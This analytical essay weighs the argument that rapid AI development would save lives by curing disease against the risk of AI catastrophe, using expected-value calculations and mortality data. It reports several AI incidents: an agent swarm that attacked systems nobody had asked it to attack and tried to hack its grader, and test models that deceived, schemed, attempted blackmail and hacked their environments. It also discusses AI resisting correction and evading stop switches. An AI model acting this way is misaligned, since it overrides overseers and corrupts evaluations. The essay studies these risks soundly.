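# The "solve everything" argument for rapid AI development, weighed against catastrophic risk

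## The argument and the terms it needs

The "solve everything" argument holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will solve most scientific and medical problems, so delaying it is wrong because more people will die. Critics answer that the same technology could kill everyone. Much of the disagreement is about which deaths to count and how likely each kind is.

Advocates usually put the argument in a sentence or two. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". A post on the forum LessWrong, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, has a more careful version. Nobody who dies today benefits from a cure that arrives next year. So if bringing the cures forward by twelve months would leave over 60 million more people alive, there is a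 serious case for building such AI as fast as possible. The post flags its scenario as "a big assumption". It is really several assumptions, and a person can accept some while rejecting others. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. Capability: advanced AI will soon solve the scientific problems behind most disease.
2. Conversion: those solutions will become longer lives, quickly and for most people.
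3. Necessity: these gains need the same AI that is dangerous, and no safer tool would deliver them in comparable time.
4. Risk: the danger that a delay would remove is smaller than the loss the delay would cause.
5. Valuation: the right measure of gain and loss is the expected number of lives, or years of life, of people now alive.
6. Permission: developers may impose the risk on everyone else.

The conclusion is that developers should build as fast as they can and that anyone who slows them down does wrong. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett (2026) comes closer than most to defending every premise, and his essay helps show which premises matter most.

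### Superintelligence, catastrophe and expected value

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), defines it in much the same way but excludes tasks such as noughts and crosses, which people already play about as well as possible. Nielsen uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that can quickly learn to match or beat an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both definitions describe systems that someone might build, and Nielsen compares pointing out what today's chatbots cannot do to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. Among existing systems, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes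 of proteins.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The catastrophe probability, which people in the field call p(doom), is narrower. It is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, so it excludes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even though that would be an existential catastrophe. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%, while Barnett thinks it very low. These figures are judgements that nobody can check by repeated experiment, and the probability they estimate is not fixed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, objects to the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*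 that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The catastrophe probability therefore depends on how developers build and launch superintelligence, and one person can consistently give a high figure for a hurried launch and a low one for a careful launch.

To weigh such chances against lives saved, both sides use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, disease kills 10 people a year in a town of 1,000. A machine would end those deaths for good, but switching it on carries a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the town switches it on today, the expected toll is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 deaths. If a year of further work would cut the risk to 3%, 10 people would die during the wait, and switching the machine on would then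 add 0.03 × 990, or about 30, expected deaths. The total would be about 40, so waiting would be better. If the year's work cut the risk only to 4.5%, the total would be about 55, and the town would do better to switch the machine on today.

The two plans are equally good if a year of work lowers the danger by a little under one percentage point. This is the town's break-even risk, expressed as a reduction. Even if the initial danger were 50%, the break-even reduction would still be about half a point. If waiting didn't lower the danger, a town that intended to use the machine eventually would gain nothing by waiting, however high the danger.

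The town might still decide never to use the machine. Counting deaths is a poor way to judge that choice, because everyone in the town dies eventually. It is better to count life-years, meaning years lived by one person, because a child killed by the machine loses more of them than a 90-year-old patient who dies waiting for it.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe

Engineers train an AI model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by programming a goal line by line, and they cannot yet tell with confidence what the finished model is aiming at. A weak system with the wrong aim is a nuisance, but one that outthinks its makers might treat their attempts to correct it as an obstacle and have the means to stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes this risk of AI takeover as advanced AI that is misaligned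 with humanity and able to overpower it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recounts a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed individual members for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei sees the incident as a small version of what he fears, a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities.

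Obedient AI could be catastrophic too. Nielsen argues that the basic issue is how much power a superintelligence gives its user or itself, and that a doomsday cult could do immense harm with a perfectly obedient one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that whoever controls superintelligence could use it to seize power, and that new weapons could emerge that nobody has yet thought of.

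These concerns also appear in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. It is part of a series that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley in Britain. The report covers biological and chemical misuse and possible loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world danger from biological and chemical weapons, because producing them remains hard in practice.

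Barnett is unconvinced by the takeover story. He argues that current models behave well in the vast majority of conversations, and that little beyond "bare logical possibility" supports the idea that they are only pretending to be good. The swarm's behaviour counts against his first claim more than his second, because the agents did misbehave, but an attack on a grader is not evidence of a long deception.

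### What remains when a premise fails

The conclusion needs all six premises, and modest doubts about each add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 26% sure that all six hold (0.8^6). The premises are not really independent. Barnett points out that nearly every story of extinction assumes AI of extraordinary ability, and that the same ability could cure ageing, so capability and danger tend to rise together. Even so, finding each premise fairly plausible is not enough to establish the conclusion. Rejecting one premise, though, usually leaves the advocate with part of the case.

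A reader might doubt that AI will be capable enough to deliver the promised benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but it predicts slower gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A reader could therefore accept the forecast for mathematics and discount it for medicine, in which case delaying AI would still mean losing some benefits, though less than if the forecast held in every field.

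How much a delay in AI would delay treatment depends on what holds treatment up. A fixed lag between discovery and treatment does not by itself shorten the delay. If every cure takes ten years to reach patients, AI that arrives a year later still means cures a year later. But if trials or clinics are the bottleneck, discoveries wait in a queue, and making them a year later may delay treatment by much less than a year. The case that remains is for expanding trial or clinic capacity.

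If the necessity premise fails, the advocate can fall back on "use existing AI faster". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, recommend something close to this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They urge people who care about the sick to speed up ordinary biomedical research and narrow AI, and to preserve the brains of the dying in the hope of later revival. Barnett replies that general-purpose agents able to do many human jobs would help health far more than narrow tools, because medicine depends on whole industries. More research money in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which first required large plants to liquefy helium. He thinks general-purpose agents are risky because they are so useful.

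The risk premise is a comparison, so it can hold for one delay and fail for another. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. In cases between these, the answer depends on what the delay achieves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint on AI's capabilities from progress in making AI safe and from the ability to judge how dangerous it is. Restraint helps only if one of the other two improves while it lasts. Amodei believes restraint would now help. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, about as strong a form of the capability premise as anyone defends, but he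 still wants to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

The valuation premise takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here those now alive. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated that a future in space could hold far more than 10²³ human lives. If those lives count, even a minuscule cut in extinction risk outweighs billions of lives saved by speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately adopts the person-affecting view, leaving the impersonal one for later work, and reaches conclusions much more favorable to speed. Without the valuation premise, the argument may still show what is in the interest of an elderly or very ill person, but it no longer settles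 what humanity should do.

The remaining question is who has permission to act, which cannot be settled by showing that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient, but a patient consents only to an operation on their own body. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty and sees the coercion in rules that would hold innovators back, rather than in development itself. If he is wrong, advocates of rapid development can still argue that the public ought to agree to it, but developers would then have to wait for the public's decision.

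All six premises leave unclear what the alternative to building superintelligence now is. The argument is most persuasive when the alternative is never building it. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that one could equally claim that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. But Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice, and an argument against never building superintelligence does not count against waiting five years to build it.

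To join the two, an advocate has to show that a pause would tend to become permanent. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) tries to do this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that progress currently depends on a surge of investment and will be hard to restart once a pause breaks that momentum. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of AI staying stopped for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace's point seems stronger over decades. Over a few years, wolajacy may well be right that funding would be slow to return, and a person-affecting calculation would have to include those years.

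### Three other arguments for speed

People often make the solve-everything argument alongside others for the same conclusion, such as the claim that AI is harmless. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown by saying that "negative forces" were predicting things that won't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). If he is right, there is no trade-off, and curing even one patient would justify full speed. The solve-everything argument is more interesting because it can hold even if AI is dangerous. Bostrom concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Evidence of danger therefore refutes the claim that AI is harmless, but in the solve-everything argument it only changes the probability of catastrophe to be weighed against the benefits.

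Another argument is that AI will make us rich. Andreessen devotes far more of the manifesto to growth, falling prices and material abundance than to medicine, and Barnett lists prosperity and a greater variety of products among the benefits of speed. Wealth may be a good reason to want AI, but it is a weaker reason to hurry, because most people who get rich five years late can still enjoy it, while those who die during the five years get nothing. The urgency of the solve-everything argument comes from those deaths, so an advocate who also cites economic growth should not treat it as equally urgent.

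The last argument, which Trump has also used, is that a rival country will build superintelligence anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes his view that whoever wins with AI wins. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he did not want to give up the American lead over China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes him and his allies making both cases together, treating AI as a contest with China and safety fears as overblown or self-serving. The rivalry argument does not depend on AI curing disease, and would apply equally to a weapon with no medical use. A treaty that both countries could verify would answer it, but would not affect the argument for developing AI to cure disease.

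Speakers seldom separate these strands. Amodei gives three reasons in one sentence for rejecting a full stop to AI development: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the second reason belongs to the solve-everything argument.

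## What the advocates promise and what they say about catastrophe

The best-known versions of the solve-everything argument come from people who build AI, invest in it or forecast its effects. Nearly all of them expect AI to end most disease, but they disagree about how soon and about what could go wrong before then.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a 2025 television interview he said the end of disease might be within reach in a decade or so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace.

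Andreessen's manifesto covers the whole economy. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) concentrates on medicine and the mind, and his companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), covers the dangers. The most sweeping promises are in *Solve Everything* (2026), a 92-page online book by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross.

| Advocate | Promise | By when | Catastrophe |
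|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An end to disease, then "everything else" | About 2035 | Signed a 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority |
| Andreessen | A technological fix for every material problem | No date | Calls such fears "unwarranted" |
| Altman | Superintelligence, then the climate and all of physics | Superintelligence perhaps by the early 2030s | Signed the same statement |
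| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | 2031 to 2036 on his fastest schedule | Signed the same statement; sets out five kinds of risk |
| Diamandis and Wissner-Gross | Fifteen "moonshots", from spare organs to fundamental physics | 2035 | A safety incident that halts progress |

The advocates date their predictions differently. Amodei counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. If it arrives in 2030, cures between 2035 and 2040 would still fit his prediction. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross name calendar years, while Andreessen sets no deadline by which his predictions could be proved wrong.

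His accusation of murder also covers more than pausing AI, although Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) presented it as a charge against a pause. The manifesto condemns "any deceleration", which would include a safety test that delayed a model by a month. It makes no exception for short delays or for tests that might prevent deaths.

### A century of biology in a decade

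Amodei gives the fullest reasons for expecting medical progress to speed up. He estimates that biology sees about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries together drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR gene editing. He thinks a large supply of very able AI researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Besides analysing data, these AI researchers would design experiments and direct laboratory robots or human assistants, as the head of a laboratory does.

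Amodei offers two main pieces of evidence that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few scientists tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The CRISPR case is suggestive, but it looks stronger in hindsight because people forget the other bacterial oddities that looked just as promising and led nowhere. Amodei claims no more than a tenfold gain, and doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for others to finish.

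He turns the tenfold gain into promises by asking what human biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. His answer includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, preventing most genetic disease, and curing most mental illness. He says AI would also prevent Alzheimer's, though damage already done might be hard to reverse.

Some of the figures exceed what this method supports. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible. But a century of 2% annual falls would leave the rate at 0.98^100, or about 13%, of today's level. Reaching 5% would take almost 150 years at that pace, so his figure requires AI to do more than compress a century of progress.

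Amodei's forecast that lifespans will double to 150 rests on a looser analogy. He reasons that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing itself. He cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. These examples are evidence that lifespans can change, but they don't show that human lifespans can double within a decade. He says that his list of forecasts has no rigorous method behind it and is almost certainly wrong in its details.

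### How *Solve Everything* proposes to solve things

Diamandis and Wissner-Gross start from a different shortage, that of expert attention. Wissner-Gross calls it "the final bottleneck" in The Innermost Loop's newsletter summary of the book, *Solve Everything*. He argues that AI removes this bottleneck by driving the price of a token, the small unit companies use to meter a model's work, towards the price of electricity. Once thinking is that cheap, the hard part is telling the machines what goals to pursue.

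The advocates propose a "targeting system", which defines a measurable result that nobody has achieved and pays whoever achieves it, whereas an ordinary leaderboard only ranks existing systems. The measure has to be "legible, adversarial, and payable", meaning that people can read the score, opponents can try to break the test, and success earns a reward. In theory, investors and AI developers will then direct their computing power to the problem without anyone planning how to solve it. Whoever solves it puts the profits into the next target, a cycle the advocates call the "Abundance Flywheel".

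Each field moves from level L0 to L5 as this happens. At L0, "The Muddle", nobody agrees on the rules or on what would count as success. At L5, the field is "solved", and its service is as routine and dependable as tap water. By that definition, a disease is solved only when patients can count on getting a cure, not when a laboratory finds one. That is harder to deliver than discoveries alone.

The schedule has three phases, starting with mathematics, computer code and physics in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials science and biology follow between 2028 and 2031, once researchers have a "Virtual Cell", a simulation that would turn the body into a software problem. Energy, climate, food and infrastructure come last, between 2032 and 2035.

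Within this schedule the authors set fifteen moonshots, in four groups:

- Human needs: organs made on demand, a doubled healthy lifespan, synthetic food to end hunger, and AI tutors for every child.
- The mind: fast links between brains and computers, the uploading of a human mind, communication with other species, and an explanation of consciousness.
- The planet: the prediction of disasters, the management and "upgrade" of ecosystems, and abundant clean energy.
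- Physics: useful quantum computers, manufacturing atom by atom, permanent settlements beyond Earth, and a solution to fundamental physics.

Ray Data Co's chapter-by-chapter notes on the book describe the same four steps for every moonshot. AI first absorbs everything known about a field. It then breaks the problem into smaller ones with tests attached, searches for solutions at almost no cost, and passes them to machines that carry them out in the physical world. The authors choose the hardest target in each field because they expect the tools built for it to solve the easier problems too. A factory able to grow a human liver, for instance, might also produce simpler tissues.

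The theory suits mathematics best. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures. A doubled healthy lifespan is much harder to score, because a direct test would take decades. Developers would need an early biological sign that a treatment slows ageing, one that a drug could not improve without making patients healthier. Amodei guesses that such a measure is the most important thing ageing research lacks. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross include the general problem in their own list of dangers, as "Spec Capture", or teaching to the test, and "Outcome Gaming", in which people manufacture problems to collect the bounties for solving them. With ageing, though, a bad target could absorb years of funding before anyone noticed.

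Daily Friend's *The Giddy Side of AI* (2026), a sympathetic newspaper column, says that none of the fifteen goals is unrealistic in principle and that only the timing and the sharing of the benefits are in dispute. That seems too generous for some of the goals. Researchers have no agreed test for an explanation of consciousness, which puts the subject at L0 on the advocates' own ladder. Even Amodei, who thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, expects it to take longer than the five to ten years in his forecast.

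### Catastrophe as lost time

Wissner-Gross writes that society has roughly 18 months to set the rules for all this before they become hard to change, and describes three possible outcomes. On the Bright Path, abundance arrives by 2035. On the Muddle Path, advertising and bureaucratic grant-making absorb the new AI. The Dark Path is "a safety incident that freezes progress entirely."

Humanity survives in all three paths, so comparing only those paths leaves out the possibility of extinction. The Dark Path is bad because the cures come late or never, which makes even the worst case a form of delay. Including extinction changes how much caution is justified. If hurrying carries a 10% chance of an incident that freezes progress for ten years, the expected delay is one year, so even a precaution that removed the danger completely would not justify waiting longer than that. If the incident kills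 everyone instead, a person with 40 years left to live loses four of them in expectation, plus a tenth of whatever extra years the cures would have brought.

According to Ray Data Co, the authors propose safeguards, including public logs of important decisions, AI engineered to admit when it doesn't know, permanent funding for "red teams" that attack systems to find their weaknesses, and automatic switches to slow or stop AI systems. The prologue is less patient in tone. It depicts a 2026 in which an "old guard" is still holding press conferences about "AI safety guidelines" while the builders win.

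Another of their proposals, "safety by attraction", would draw most computing power and talent into public moonshots, leaving little for malicious actors to use. Ray Data Co wonders whether abundant computing would also make attacks cheaper. On the book's own premises it should, because if machine thinking costs little more than electricity, a terrorist group doesn't need a large share of the world's supply. Attraction also wouldn't help if the danger came from a moonshot's own AI pursuing the wrong aim. The stop switches are meant for cases like that, but a system that could outthink its operators might find a way around them.

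### Denying the danger, accepting it, or managing it

In 2023 Axios described a debate between people who wanted to pause or restrict AI and optimists who opposed limits. The optimists hold at least three different views of the danger, and each needs a different defence.

Some advocates deny that there is much danger. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, beside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and attributes the fears to resentment. That is a theory about why people worry, and it doesn't answer their arguments. His better argument is that excessive caution blocked nuclear power and did the world great harm. But a reactor accident cannot kill everyone, so the precedent shows that caution can do harm without showing that it would do more harm than good here. Fortune (2023) published a reply asking who was seriously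 proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The first question now has less force, because a halt to general-purpose AI would also halt its medical uses.

A more technical denial is that AI has no more source of hostile impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei attributes this view to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and replies that models under test have already deceived, schemed, attempted blackmail and cheated by hacking their test environments. Those incidents don't show that a model would try to take over the world, but they are evidence against the claim that AI has no source of harmful behaviour.

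Other advocates accept that the danger may be real but think the risk is worth taking. The main defenders of this view are essayists and philosophers, including Barnett and Bostrom. Company leaders have less reason to state it so plainly, because it would be difficult to tell customers that a product may kill them, even if the odds are favourable.

The company leaders mostly say they want speed and safeguards together. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to pursue what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Advocates in this group have to say whether they would delay release or go ahead without the safeguards if superintelligence were ready to sell before alignment was solved.

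Amodei has addressed the risk of catastrophe more fully than most advocates, and his position has changed. In January 2026 he rejected the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, but called the combination of intelligence, independent action and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger". He thought "our odds are good" if people acted decisively and carefully. He still considered stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He favoured the smaller step of denying authoritarian countries advanced chips to gain a lead of a few years, and using part of that lead to build more carefully.

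He argued against a larger slowdown on the grounds that other companies would continue if one stopped, and that authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped. His argument did not depend on the needs of sick people. Later in 2026 he supported slowing down, though he was as hopeful about medicine as before, and by September other AI chief executives had also called for a slowdown.

### Who gains from being believed

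Most of these advocates would profit from the future they describe. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Wissner-Gross's website says he has founded, advised or invested in more than 36 of them. Diamandis founded XPRIZE, which offers prize money for meeting technical targets, an approach his book recommends. Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year. He wrote in 2024 that he had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

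Warnings can also be profitable. Quartz remarked that Amodei delivered his from "a podium built out of venture capital", and saying that a product might threaten civilisation makes it sound powerful. Amodei reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it publicly supported regulation, so that support does not seem to have cost the company much. Critics outside the industry have less money at stake, but they too have books to sell, donors to persuade and reputations that depend on the danger being real.

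These interests are a reason to check people's claims, particularly private judgements such as a probability of catastrophe, but they are poor evidence about whether the claims are true. Amodei's cancer figure goes beyond the trend he cites whether or not he owns shares in Anthropic, and someone's income from a book predicting a takeover by misaligned AI doesn't affect how deadly a takeover would be.

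## Counting the lives that delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and advocates of speed often count those deaths as the result of a day's delay. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. Published estimates support these figures. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which reproduces United Nations projections, gives 63.1 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 8.3 billion. It is harder to estimate how many of these deaths better medicine would prevent, and how much longer each person saved would live.

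### What people die of

Most people die of noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, which do not spread from person to person. These diseases' share of deaths rose from 58% in 2000 to 74% in 2023, according to *Public health round-up* (2026), a news column in the World Health Organization's bulletin. The table below follows the breakdown in Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, except that the figures for injuries and for other noncommunicable diseases were calculated by subtraction.

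| Cause | Share of deaths, 2023 | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases | 32% | 19 |
| Cancers | 18% | 11 |
| Other noncommunicable diseases | 25% | 15 |
| Infectious diseases | 14% | 8 |
| Maternal, newborn and nutritional causes | 3.6% | 2 |
| Injuries | about 7% | 4 |

The World Health Organization (WHO) reports deaths from individual diseases in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). In 2023, ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, killed 9.5 million people. Stroke killed 6.8 million, dementia 2.1 million and diabetes 2.0 million.

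These numbers are less certain than they look. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026*, only about 12 million of the year's 61 million deaths came with meaningful information about the cause, so statisticians had to model the rest. Their estimates can differ. WHO estimates that deaths from HIV and AIDS have fallen by 62% since 2000, while *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) estimates 44%. The figures for the broad groups in the table are more reliable than the figure for any one disease.

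New science could help most with noncommunicable diseases, because doctors can often slow heart failure, dementia or advanced cancer but seldom reverse them. The case is weaker for infections. In 2023 tuberculosis killed about 1.0 million people, diarrhoeal diseases 1.1 million and measles 144,000, according to Global Burden of Disease estimates. Measles has had a vaccine for decades and antibiotics cure most tuberculosis, so few of these patients needed a new discovery. AI might still help deliver existing medicines or find a drug for a resistant strain. For injuries, better surgery would save some people, but non-medical changes such as safer roads and fewer wars would save more.

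A cure for all heart disease and all cancer would therefore avert about half of the world's deaths. Preventing a little over half of cancer deaths, which would be extraordinary by past standards, would avert a tenth. To avert nearly all deaths, AI would have to end ageing, infections in poor countries and fatal accidents.

### The cost of a delay

Suppose AI would eventually avert B deaths a year, reaching that number gradually as cures arrive one by one and spread. A delay of d years postpones this whole rise by d years, which results in about B × d additional deaths, whatever the shape of the rise.

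For example, AI medicine might avert 3 million deaths in its first year, 6 million in its second, and so on up to 30 million in its tenth year and every year after that. If it started a year late, it would avert 3 million fewer deaths in each of the first ten years and the same number each year after that, for a total loss of 30 million. The loss from a one-year delay would be the same if AI averted 30 million deaths a year from the start. In general, if b(t) is the number of deaths averted in year t and d is the delay in years, the loss is the sum of b(t) − b(t − d) over all years, which equals B × d if b(t) levels off at B.

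Delay would therefore still lose many lives even if the rollout were slow, but the losses would be spread over a longer period. If the build-up takes many decades, some of the people who lose out are not yet born, and a strict person-affecting count would exclude them. The formula also assumes that there is no existing backlog of discoveries awaiting clinical trials.

Medicine would also improve without AI, which limits how many deaths a delay would cause. Suppose AI would avert 30 million deaths a year from the day it arrived, while ordinary research, improving steadily, would take 20 years to reach the same point. A one-year delay would then cause about 29 million deaths, compared with 30 million if ordinary medicine did not improve. A five-year delay would cause 131 million instead of 150 million. Never building the AI would cause 300 million, whereas without ordinary progress the total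 would grow forever. Because ordinary medicine needs time to catch up, its progress is a weak reply to objections to a short pause, but a strong reply to the claim that giving up superintelligence means giving up the cures for good.

Twenty years would be fast by recent standards. The world's age-adjusted death rate fell by 30% between 2000 and 2023, according to the Global Burden of Disease study. The pace varies greatly by disease. WHO reports that in high-income countries, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% over the same period and deaths from stroke by 26%, even though the population aged. Deaths from dementia in those countries nearly quadrupled. If AI could cure dementia, the lives lost to a delay would probably be close to the full B × d.

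### The break-even risk

The break-even sum for the town with the dangerous machine also works for the whole world. Let s be the share of deaths that AI medicine would avert. About 0.75% of people die each year, so a delay of d years costs the lives of s × d × 0.75% of humanity. Cutting the catastrophe probability by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 1% of humanity. Counting only the deaths of people now alive, the delay pays for itself when it cuts the catastrophe probability by more than

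s × d × 0.75 percentage points.

The next table gives this break-even risk, with the number of deaths from delay in brackets.

| Share of deaths AI would avert | One-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 points (62 million) | 3.75 points (310 million) |
| 50% | 0.38 points (31 million) | 1.9 points (155 million) |
| 10% | 0.08 points (6 million) | 0.38 points (31 million) |

Someone who expects AI to cure heart disease and cancer, and nothing else, should accept a one-year delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.6%. Whether a year's delay would lower the risk that much is a question about AI safety, which counting deaths doesn't help answer.

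The table's thresholds are slightly too high when the danger is small and much too high when it is large. A patient who dies during the delay would have been saved only if the launch had gone well, so the exact threshold is the table's figure multiplied by the chance that a launch after the delay would succeed. A one-year delay in which every avertable death occurs needs to remove about 0.68 percentage points of risk if that chance is 90%, and about 0.38 points if it is 50%. People who think superintelligence is very dangerous should therefore accept a pause that removes less risk.

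### Deaths and life-years

A patient saved from a heart attack at 80 may die of cancer at 90. Unless AI cures ageing, averting a death only postpones it. Counting life-years rather than deaths avoids the mistake of treating those ten extra years as a whole life.

Suppose a cure gives an old patient 10 more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Each death from delay then counts for a quarter as much as each death from catastrophe, so every threshold falls to a quarter. With s at 100%, a one-year delay needs to cut the danger by 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.75.

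Ten years may be too few for the average patient. The GBD collaborators put the mean age at death in 2023 at 63, and counted 1.8 billion years of life lost to 60 million deaths, or about 30 years each. Child deaths raise this average. The group of causes that includes infections and newborn deaths took about 54 years per death, and all other causes about 25. But the collaborators measured each loss against the lowest death rates that any country has achieved at each age, and a person whom a new drug saves from a stroke usually has worse prospects than that. By the same standard, the average person would lose more than 40 years to extinction, so dividing 30 by 40 understates how far the thresholds fall. For ordinary cures, they probably fall to between a quarter and three quarters of their original values.

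A cure for ageing would remove the discount and return the threshold to 0.75 points a year. A 90-year-old who no longer aged could expect as many further years as a 20-year-old, so a patient who died a month before the cure would lose as much as anyone killed in a catastrophe. The case for hurrying is weaker when the medical promise is more modest, because ordinary cures avert a smaller share of deaths and add fewer years for each death they avert.

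Counting life-years also includes a benefit of delay that counting deaths leaves out. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, launching it a year later gives everyone another year of life. One participant in a forum debate with Barnett asked whether this alone might justify a five-year pause. Barnett agreed that it would justify delaying an asteroid, which has no benefits to postpone, but pointed out that pausing AI would also postpone the cures.

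The two effects can be compared in expected years of life per person. If the probability of catastrophe is 10% and waiting does not reduce it, a one-year delay gives each person an expected 0.1 extra years. If the cures would add 10 years to the life of everyone who dies in the meantime, the delay loses each person about 0.07 years (0.75% annual mortality × 10 years × a 90% chance of no catastrophe). The delay is therefore slightly better, and on these assumptions it is better whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 7%. If a cure for ageing would add 1,000 years, though, the probability would have to exceed 88%. Barnett's answer is therefore strong if AI ends ageing, but it fails at quite ordinary levels of risk if AI only cures diseases.

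### Barnett's comparison

Barnett compared the deaths that would occur during a ten-year pause in AI development with the reduction in risk it might bring. He was replying to someone who had once argued that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe was enough to make preventing it a priority. Barnett supposed that the chance was 2% and that the pause would halve it. He expected about 68 million deaths a year and assumed that AI medicine could have prevented all of them. On these assumptions, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths, or 8.3% of humanity, and cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. He added that the toll would exceed the combined tolls of both world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of China's deadliest conflicts.

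The comparison is correct given its assumptions. A pause would still be the worse option if AI averted only half of those deaths, or if each cure added only 10 years of life instead of 40. If both were true, the two options would be about equal.

The assumed 2% risk matters more. If the risk starts at 2%, even perfect safety work can remove only two percentage points, which at Barnett's death rate justifies a delay of about two years and five months, so no ten-year pause could pass this test. He notes that even a two-year pause would fail if it only halved the risk. But if the risk started at 20% and a ten-year pause halved it, the pause would be worthwhile, because it would remove ten percentage points of risk while 8.3% of people died during the delay.

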